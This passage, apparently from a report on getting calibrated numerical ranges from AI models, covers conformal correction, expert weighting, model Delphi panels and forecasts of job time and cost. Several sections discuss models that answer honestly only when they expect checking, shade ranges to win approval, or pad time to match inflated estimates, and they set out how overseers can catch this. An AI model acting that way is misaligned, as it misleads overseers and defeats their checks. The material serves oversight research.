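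The earlier derivation also shows how large this effect is for ranges. Suppose a model gains b points for each unit it narrows its range, on top of the interval score. At the 90% level, the best lower end l then satisfies F(l) = (1 + b)/20, and the same probability lies above the upper end. With b = 1, each tail holds 10% instead of 5%, so the best "90%" range has 80% coverage. Human raters who prefer narrow ranges could create an incentive like this during training, even if the developer also uses a proper score.

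Slight shading is hard to detect because, as Lovén and colleagues show, the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the distortion. Detecting a distortion half as large takes about four times as many. One of their remedies is to separate the roles, which an overseer could do by getting the range from a model that gains nothing if the job goes ahead.

A score also needs a true value to compare with the range. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the rewards from real-world forecasts as sparse and delayed, and warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises what happened. Some true values never become known. If an overseer rejects every job whose range has a high upper end, nobody learns how long those jobs would have taken, and the score covers only the jobs that looked quick.

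A model with some other aim could also give honest ranges when it expects someone to check them and distort the rest. Its scores would then look good even though the ranges that mattered most were wrong. Mixing unmarked questions with known answers into the real ones would make this harder, if the model can't tell them apart.

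## Can ranges be corrected afterwards with questions whose answers are known?

An overseer can correct a model's ranges with questions whose answers are known, if the new questions resemble the known ones and the model stays the same. The method, called conformal correction, measures how far the model's ranges missed the known answers and widens new ranges to match. It has brought models whose ranges were much too narrow close to the requested coverage, which no change of wording has done. But the corrected ranges can be too wide to be useful, and their coverage holds only on average.

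### How the correction works

Epstein and colleagues used a standard version of the method. For 90% ranges, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model for 90% ranges on n questions to which you know the answers and it doesn't.
2. For each question, record how far the true value lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
3. Sort these figures from smallest to largest. Multiply n + 1 by 0.9, round up, and take the figure in that position. Call it q.
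4. Lower the bottom end and raise the top end of every new range by q.

If the stated ranges were too wide to begin with, q is negative and the new ranges shrink.

Suppose a model gave ranges for how many hours 19 jobs would take, and the jobs are now finished. Eleven ranges contained the true figure, and the other eight missed by 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 30 hours. Since 0.9 × 20 = 18, q is the 18th smallest of the 19 results, which is 12. A new range of 30 to 50 hours becomes 18 to 62. The size of the worst miss makes no difference here, so q would still be 12 if a units error had made that miss 3,000 hours instead of 30.

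*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out in full the ranking argument behind the guarantee. If the answer to the new question were also known, all 20 figures could be ranked. If the 20 questions were equally likely to have come in any order (*exchangeability*), the new figure is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The corrected range contains the truth when the new figure is one of the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. The argument does not depend on how the model produced its ranges, so the guarantee holds however bad they are.

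The correction needs at least 9 questions with known answers for 90% ranges, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the position in step 3 falls past the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide range would meet the guarantee.

Even above the minimum, a small set of known questions can be unrepresentative by luck. The 90% is an average over all the sets you might have drawn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a formula for how much actual coverage varies from set to set. By that formula, with 19 known questions, the corrected ranges' coverage is between 77% and 98% nine times in ten. With 100, it is between about 85% and 95%. The paper suggests using about 1,000, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

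### Adding a fixed amount or multiplying the width

Adding the same amount to every range makes sense only when errors on different questions are similar in size. If the known questions mix percentages with salaries, the misses on salaries will set q, and the correction will widen a range for a percentage by thousands. FermiEval avoids this because its answers are powers of ten and the correction applies to the exponent. With q = 2, a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ becomes 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶, so each end moves by a factor of 100. Taking logarithms does the same for any positive quantities.

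Hobor and colleagues, whose questions did mix percentages with much larger quantities, multiplied the stated width instead. They divided the error of each best estimate by the width of its stated range and chose q from these ratios by the same ranking rule. Each corrected range extends q times the stated width on either side of the best estimate. For example, if a model estimates a percentage at 18, with a range of 15 to 21, and q is 3, the corrected range is 18 ± (3 × 6), or 0 to 36.

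Multiplying suits a model whose ranges are wider where its errors are larger, and works badly when the widths give little information about the errors. Multiplying a range of zero width by any q leaves it at zero, and FermiEval instructed models to give the same number for both ends if they were sure enough of one power of ten. Adding is safer in that case. Angelopoulos and Bates also tend to prefer starting from two quantiles and adding, because a general measure of uncertainty such as a standard deviation may not be proportional to the distance between the quantiles. The average guarantee holds with either method, but a poor choice can make the ranges useless.

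### Coverage and width after correction

Epstein and colleagues learned the correction from 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. Coverage came very close to the requested level for all three commercial models. The interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses, improved at every level.

| Confidence level | GPT-4o-mini's score as stated | GPT-4o-mini's score after correction | Average fall across three models |
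|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 25% |
| 95% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 28% |
| 99% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 59% |

The 54% fall reported in the paper's abstract matches only the result for GPT-4o-mini at the 99% level. For that model, the corrected ranges also scored better at every level than ranges built from token probabilities.

The paper doesn't report how wide the corrected ranges were, but a minimum can be calculated from the scores. At the 90% level, moving each end outward by q powers of ten adds 2q to the score for the extra width, and lowers it by at most 20q for each range that had missed the answer. Since 37% of GPT-4o-mini's ranges had missed, the average score could fall by at most 7.4q − 2q = 5.4q. It fell by 7.1, so q must be at least 1.3. Because every end and every answer is a whole power of ten, q must in fact be at least 2. Even where the model had given a single power of ten,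 the top of the corrected range is therefore at least 10,000 times the bottom. Such a range can rule out absurd values, but it is little help in planning.

Hobor and colleagues started from much lower coverage, between 9% and 44% for 95% ranges. After correction, coverage approached 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and data source. They write that the ranges had to become 2 to 5 times as wide, but those figures are typical values of q, and their formula extends the range by q times its width on both sides. The corrected ranges were therefore 4 to 10 times as wide as the stated ones. A range of 6 percentage points would grow to between 24 and 60, and a 60-point range gives very little information about a percentage. An honest range has to be wide if a model's estimates are often 20 points off, so the width is hardly a fault of the correction.

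Some of the width may be due to chance, though. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of each model's answers as known questions, which is at most 30 per data source. For 95% ranges, the ranking rule picks the largest figure when there are between 19 and 38 known questions, so one very bad estimate could set the width of every corrected range in its group. They also recommend at least 15 known questions, which is too few for 95% ranges because using the largest of 15 figures guarantees coverage of only 15/16, or about 94%.

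*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had mixed results with ranges for the ratings that models give when they grade text. Most of the conformal methods it tried came close to 90% coverage on summaries. On written reasoning, most fell short, and the few that succeeded gave wide ranges. The paper suggests that this may be because there were far fewer reasoning examples.

### What the average can hide

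The 90% guarantee can hold even if the ranges miss on every hard question, as long as hard questions are at most a tenth of the total and every other range contains the true answer. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, no method can promise 90% coverage for every individual question without further assumptions.

An overseer can reduce the problem by correcting each group of questions separately, if each group has enough questions with known answers. QuantSightBench suggests grouping questions by the size of the quantity. Most models' ranges missed more often on large quantities, so a single correction would probably leave those ranges too narrow. The overseer would have to group questions by the model's estimate, because nobody knows the true value of a new quantity in advance.

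The guarantee also fails if the overseer acts on only some of the ranges. Suppose they approve every job whose corrected upper end is below 50 hours. The approved jobs will include disproportionately many that the model underestimated, so more than the expected share will overrun their upper ends. To check for this, the overseer should calculate coverage for the approved jobs alone.

### When the questions or the model change

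A correction learned from one kind of question may be too small for another. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, address this by giving more weight to the known questions that most resemble the new ones:

1. Software turns every question, known or new, into a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings.
2. A classifier learns to tell the known questions from the new ones.
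3. The more a known question looks like a new one to the classifier, the more weight it gets.
4. The weighted figures determine the correction.

The weighted method requires the text of the new questions but not their answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it gave more reliable coverage than the standard method, especially when the known and new questions differed a lot. Lin and colleagues corrected sets of multiple-choice options, so the result may not carry over to numerical ranges. Weighting also can't help when no known question resembles the new ones, or when the model's errors on the same kind of question have changed.

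A new version of the model can change those errors. In Vivalt's study, GPT-5.1's 80% ranges were too narrow, while its successors' were about right. By the bell-curve calculation, applying a correction learned from GPT-5.1 to a well-calibrated successor would have made its ranges needlessly wide, raising their coverage to about 92%. If a new version were more overconfident than the old one, the corrected ranges would still be too narrow, which is more dangerous. A new prompt or a different reasoning effort could have similar effects, so the overseer should repeat the known questions after any such change.

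The correction also fails if the model treats the known questions differently from the others. If it saw the answers in training, its ranges for those questions will rarely miss, and the correction will be too small for everything else. Using questions about events after the end of training avoids this problem. The correction would also be too small if the model recognised a test and answered it more carefully, and the ranking argument does not rule this out.

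#### Updating the correction after every answer

When answers keep arriving, the overseer can keep adjusting. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, widens the ranges after each miss and narrows them after each hit. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version with this rule:

new q = old q + η × (1 − α) after a miss, or old q − η × α after a hit

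η sets the step size. For 90% ranges with η = 5 hours, a miss adds 4.5 hours to q and a hit subtracts 0.5 hours, so q stays level when one range in ten misses.

This method's guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even if the model or the questions change along the way. Suppose each range extends q hours either side of the model's best estimate, and no estimate is more than 50 hours off. If q starts between 0 and 50, the number of misses never differs from a tenth of the number of questions by more than (50 + 5)/5 = 11. Coverage must therefore be within 10 percentage points of 90% after 110 questions, and within one point after 1,100.

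Long-run coverage can be good even when individual ranges are poor. A range that follows a miss is wider because of the miss, even if the new question is easy. Gui and colleagues prove that very strict control of long-run coverage makes this unavoidable. Over 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a calibrated judge's coverage 3 points from 90%. A rule that holds coverage closer than that must sometimes make ranges too wide or too narrow to offset earlier luck. They show that a looser rule avoids this problem if its tolerance shrinks no faster than normal chance variation. Their method uses the ordinary conformal correction and overrides it only when coverage is about to leave the permitted band.

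Several other methods from 2026 deal with related problems:

- **Detecting a change.** *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) checks coverage in many different blocks of time. If coverage swings between 95% and 85%, the average since the start can look perfect while the current ranges are too narrow.
- **Uneven difficulty.** *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives more weight to recent questions that resemble the new one, and also adjusts the confidence level after each hit or miss.
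- **Reactions to earlier ranges.** *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) allows for limited feedback and for data that respond to the ranges already given, as might happen when an overseer's decisions affect which jobs come next.

All of these methods learn from answers as they arrive. If a job takes six months, the correction will lag behind any change in the model by at least that long, and many labs release new models more than twice a year.

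### Choosing experts by their record

With human experts, the best-known use of known questions is to decide whom to trust. Roger Cooke's method, usually called the Classical Model, dates from the late 1980s, and organisations have used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and melting ice sheets. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works:

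1. Experts give quantiles, typically the 5%, 50% and 95%, for the quantities of interest and for roughly ten questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.
2. Each expert gets an accuracy score, which is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
3. Each expert also gets an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower distributions.
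4. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight.
5. The weighted average of the experts' distributions is the panel's answer.

Colson and Cooke stress that the method doesn't adjust anyone's judgments. An overprecise expert loses influence, but nobody widens that expert's ranges.

The last step averages whole distributions because averaging the ends of ranges can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability over both original ranges. The same problem can arise when combining ranges from several AI models, and the same solution applies.

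#### How well does it work?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviews 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of the experts did so badly on questions with known answers that a calibrated expert would have had less than a 5% chance of doing as badly. To test weighting experts by their performance on these questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and scored each panel on the rest. Performance-weighted panels had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies.

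The gain came from narrower ranges. The weighted panels' accuracy scores averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5. These scores are rough because each test used only a few questions, but based on them, someone mainly worried about coverage has no reason to prefer the weighted panel.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also objects that an early comparison, in which Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, measured success by the same product of scores that sets the weights. Colson and Cooke cite a test on older data that partly answers this. For questions that had not been used to set the weights, the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74% of 75 million predictions. But Clemen's preliminary test had favoured the weights in only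 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance, and Lin and Cheng's test of 40 studies had found no significant difference. Both tests left out one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue is biased against the weights, because an expert loses weight whenever the omitted question is one they answered well.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions whose answers were known, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%.

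*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models that give probabilities for possible answers. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure. Their advantage was clearest when the panel included unreliable models.

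Weighting can't correct a panel's ranges if its members are all overprecise in the same direction. Every model that Hobor and colleagues tested was severely overprecise, so picking the best one would not have been enough. An overseer with several models could average their distributions, then apply a conformal correction to the panel's ranges, using questions with known answers that weren't used to set the weights.

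## Which way of asking should an overseer use?

An overseer who can compare a model's past ranges with the true figures should ask for the low and high ends separately and use that record to correct them. The record matters more than the wording of the question. If the true figures never become known, the overseer can only ask several models, look for contradictions and assume the stated ranges are too narrow.

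### When does the truth come out?

Overseers mostly want to know how likely or large a harm is, how well a model will do on a task, and what a planned action will cost or achieve. The available remedies for ranges that are too narrow depend on when anyone will learn the true figure.

An overseer can check some estimates soon after the AI gives them, such as how long a coding job will take or what score a report will get. An overseer who delegates such work every day could have dozens of outcomes within weeks, enough to measure how often the AI's ranges contain the true value and to correct the ranges.

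The effect of a price change on annual sales takes much longer to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The overseer can instead test the current model on older questions whose answers came out after its training ended, as Vivalt did with economics studies.

The overseer never learns the true value of other figures, such as the probability that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that this probability is a rate under stated assumptions, so the outcome of a single attack is consistent with many rates. The cost of a plan that the overseer rejects is also unknowable. Coverage, scoring and conformal correction need true answers, so for these figures the overseer can use them only on stand-in questions whose answers are known.

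### Estimating risks with a panel of models

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a standard way to get such risk estimates from human experts. It typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone involved with language models:

1. Five copies of a model each receive the same evidence and a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.
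2. Each gives an estimate, a "plausibility range" and its reasons, without seeing the others' answers.
3. Another copy acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and arguments anonymously.
4. The panelists revise their estimates, and the software takes the mean or median.

The panels first estimated figures that could be checked, the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. A panel saw the other agents' results and estimated the missing one. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other results was off by 12 to 20 points. These tests used only one round, so they don't show whether the mediator helps.

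The ranges were much worse than the estimates. They contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals.

The panels also agreed with human experts on many questions. In a study of how much AI would help someone develop malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by almost 17. But the AI panels and human experts disagreed on open-ended counts and distant forecasts. Human experts thought the most capable AI would raise the number of ransomware groups from 10 to 30, while GPT-5.1's panel estimated 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's estimated 175.

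One disagreement between the panelists and the human experts came from the wording of the question. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. When asked for the average ransom, four of the five panelists on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims, while the human experts started from $550,000. When the question specified victims who pay, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000. Asking for a range would not have revealed this problem, because each panelist could have been confident in its answer while answering a different question from the one intended.

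The discussion made the error worse, because the one Claude panelist who had read the question correctly saw that the others were far lower and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. Across the ransomware questions, the difference between personas on the same model shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5 after mediation, while the difference between models hardly changed, from 4.8 to 4.4. An overseer who wants a range should therefore keep the first-round answers and use several models, because five personas on one model mostly repeat that model's view.

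### Predicting how good a piece of work is

A score on open-ended work is easier to check, because a person or another model can mark some examples. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, tried to predict such scores as 95% ranges for summaries, translations, code and answers to questions. They used a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 11B, and compared two approaches:

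- **Asking.** The model sees up to 16 scored examples and states a best estimate and a 95% range for a new piece of work.
- **Measuring agreement.** The model does the task three times. Software measures how similar the three results are and uses scored examples to convert that similarity into a range.

With 16 scored examples each, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.22 for asking and 0.17 for agreement. With the full training data, the agreement method's ranges contained the true value about 79% of the time, compared with about 44% for the stated ranges. Both fell short of 95%, but agreement was clearly the better starting point.

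Part of the remaining shortfall may come from the software's statistical method, which estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among many small prediction rules. That disagreement can show how precisely the data estimate the average score, but not how much individual pieces of work vary around it. The overseer could fix this with a conformal correction, although 16 examples would be too few for 95% ranges.

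Asking an agent to grade its own work seems no better. In a preliminary test in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their programs' scores by about 20 percentage points on average.

### Predicting what a job will cost

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents for ranges partway through a job. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each up to a certain step and asked the same model how much more it would spend, or whether finishing had become impossible. On software repairs that eventually succeeded, the ranges contained the true remaining cost from 6.5% of the time for Qwen3 235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2. In all twenty combinations of model and task, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high.

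Training a small model on one of the tasks, a box-pushing puzzle, raised coverage from 10.5% to 47%. Coverage could go higher than that, because the score used to judge the ranges favours narrow ones. If a model's belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, the best-scoring range covers the true value only about 55% of the time.

Estimates of time tend instead to be too high. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs. Claude Fable 5.1's forecasts were too high 63% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 83%. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's and GPT-4o's estimates for short tasks were typically four to six times too long. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have read how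 long such work takes people but have no information about their own speed, which depends on the hardware and the network.

A correction learned from time estimates would therefore be wrong for token costs. These errors also show how wide an honest range must be. If Fable 5.1 forecasts 60 minutes, the centre of the range should be about 46 minutes, because its forecasts are about 1.3 times too high on average. If the remaining errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% range runs from about 7 minutes to just over 5 hours.

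### Checks that need no true answer

An overseer can find some bad answers without knowing the truth, because the answers contradict each other. The simplest check is that the 5% quantile must be below the 95% quantile for the same quantity. Another check compares a part with its whole. For example, a genus of birds can't contain more species than its family, so each quantile for the number of species in the genus must be no higher than the same quantile for the family.

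*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) used this check on six models. Each model gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the number of species in various genera, families and orders. Each group had a separate session so that the model couldn't copy its earlier answers. Only two answers, both from Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a higher estimate for a group than for the larger group containing it. Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but not the larger Claude models, also sometimes gave a genus and its family the same size, as if they had confused the two levels.

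A companion post, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, reports that no model gave its three quantiles in the wrong order. This is weak evidence, because the models wrote all three in one reply and could easily keep them in order. Asking for each quantile in a separate session would be a harder test, but unstable answers would still usually pass. If each end of the range varied between sessions with a standard deviation of half the range's width, the ends would cross only about 8% of the time.

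When checking estimates for the parts of a job against the estimate for the whole, the overseer should compare average times, because these add up and the ends of ranges may not. Suppose a job has two independent parts, and the AI's belief about how long each will take is a normal distribution with a mean of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 2. Each part's 95% quantile is 13.3 hours, which would add up to 26.6, but the whole job's is only 24.7 because both parts are unlikely to run very late together.

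Passing these checks doesn't make a range trustworthy. A model that multiplied every count by ten would still put genera below families, and halving the width of every range would usually leave the order intact. Claude Opus 4.8 had no strict violations in the bird test, but according to the companion post, only 19 of its 28 cases were both "coherent and right". A contradiction is still a good reason to reject an answer or reword a question.

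### The options compared

| Way of asking | Evidence in people | Evidence in models | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Last or tied for last in every comparison | Usually too narrow, often by a lot | One question | Older models ignore the confidence level |
| Two-point | Coverage rose 18 points in one study, none in another | Good 80% ranges in Vivalt's study, but no plain range for comparison | Two questions, preferably in separate conversations | The second answer may follow the first |
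| Interval evaluation | Much less overprecision when judging other people's ranges | Reasoning models did well on lifespans; older chat models did badly | A range to judge, and several questions to reach 90% | Some models' probabilities barely change with the width |
| Full distribution | Coverage rose 15 to 45 points | No direct test with numerical bins | Well-chosen bins with open ends | The bins affect the width |
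| Repeated sampling | No close equivalent in the studies of formats | Agreement between outputs predicted scores better than asking did | Many replies, and control over randomness if possible | Every reply can share the same error |
| Conformal correction | Panels usually weight experts instead | Close to the requested coverage in two studies | At least 9 known answers for 90% ranges, preferably 100 or more | Very wide ranges; breaks when the questions or the model change |

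Conformal correction can be applied to the output of any other method in the table, so the overseer can combine it with a better question. The question format still matters because correction works best on ranges that are already wider for harder jobs. Two-point questions are a sensible default. They use few resources, define each end of the range exactly, and let an overseer who only needs to know how much time to reserve ask for the upper end alone.

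### A worked case: how long will a coding task take?

Suppose an overseer wants a 90% range for the hours an agent will need to add a feature to a program, and has records of 39 similar tasks the agent finished.

1. Define the quantity as the agent's own working time, from receiving the task to handing in the result, for a named model and reasoning effort.
2. In one new conversation, ask for the number of hours that the job has a 5% chance of exceeding. In another, ask for the number that it has a 5% chance of finishing within. Ask separately how likely the agent is to finish at all.
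3. In another new conversation, present the upper figure as someone else's and ask how likely the job is to take longer. If the answer is above 5%, move up a list of figures fixed in advance until it is 5% or less.
4. Correct each end using the 39 past tasks, after putting them through the same questions.
5. Run the job without showing the agent the range. Record the time with a clock the agent can't change, and add the result to the records.

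Suppose step 2 gives a range of 2 to 6 hours. In step 3, the model estimates a 20% chance of exceeding 6 hours, a 10% chance of exceeding 8 and a 4% chance of exceeding 10, so the overseer uses the more cautious upper end of 10 hours instead of 6.

For step 4, the overseer divides each past job's actual time by the upper end the model gave for it and sorts the 39 results. Since 0.95 × (39 + 1) = 38, the correction is the 38th smallest result. If that is 1.4, the upper end rises from 10 to 14 hours. For the lower end, the overseer divides each lower figure by the actual time and again takes the 38th smallest result. If that is 4, the lower end falls from 2 hours to half an hour. The actual time should fall above the corrected upper end at most 5% of the time, and below the corrected lower end at most 5% of the time, so the range of 0.5 to 14 hours should have at least 90% coverage on average.

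Correcting each end of the range separately suits agents that overestimate how long they will take. If the upper figures were nearly always far too high, the correction might be 0.6, and the upper end would drop to 6 hours. With 39 past tasks, the correction still depends partly on luck. Nine times in ten, the true share of jobs that finish within the corrected upper end will be between about 88% and 99%.

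The overseer should also compare the model's corrected ranges with a range calculated from the past times alone. If the corrected ranges are no narrower on average, the model's estimates add nothing. This is a real possibility, as Lin and colleagues found that extrapolating from spending so far was often competitive with the agents' estimates of total cost in a warehouse simulation.

#### Which steps rest on evidence?

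Step 4 has the firmest support, a proof plus tests on Fermi questions and population statistics. The proof requires the past tasks to resemble the new one, and the overseer has to judge whether they do. Learning the correction only from finished jobs is also a judgment call. Including two unfinished jobs among the 39 would push the upper end of the range to infinity. Excluding them means the range applies only if the agent finishes, so the overseer asks about that separately in step 2.

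There is good evidence for specifying whose time the AI should estimate. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself. For rebuilding one large program, it estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. Swapping "complete" for "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%.

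The case for asking about the two ends separately rests on experiments with people, and the case for presenting the upper figure as someone else's extends results about multiple-choice answers. The evidence from lifespans suggests that reasoning models can do step 3, but nobody seems to have tested it on job times. Hiding the range from the working agent is a precaution. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that asking for a forecast in the same turn as the work could change how long the agent works, but they didn't isolate the effect.

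During a long job, an overseer should ask again partway through whether the agent can still finish. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping when a model first answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The warnings usually came late, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the agent can finish.

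### When the model gains from its own range

A model gains from stating a low upper end if it wants a job approved, or a high one if it wants more time or money. Scoring alone can't remove these incentives, but the overseer can avoid them by asking a different model that has no stake in the decision and doesn't know the approval threshold. Asking about another model's work needn't change the question much. In the preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, models expected "a frontier AI agent" to take only slightly longer than they would themselves.

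An overseer can use a model's past results to correct a bias that is the same on every job. But a model that understates the upper end of its range only when approval is in doubt will look honest on routine jobs, so the overseer should separately check how often the range contains the true value on jobs close to the approval threshold. If there are too few of these jobs to check, it is safer to ask several models and plan around the highest upper end any of them gives.

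Inflated ranges are harder to catch, because an agent can make them accurate by using all the time it is given. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra to work 16 times longer on the same task, it ran about 12 times longer, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. In 14 of 158 runs, it appeared to finish and then slept. The agent was following an instruction to work for a set time, and the researchers don't treat this as evasion. But if an overseer reserved 14 hours for a one-hour job and told the agent so, the job could take 14 hours and appear to confirm the estimate. Running a random sample of jobs with no stated time limit would show how long the work otherwise takes.
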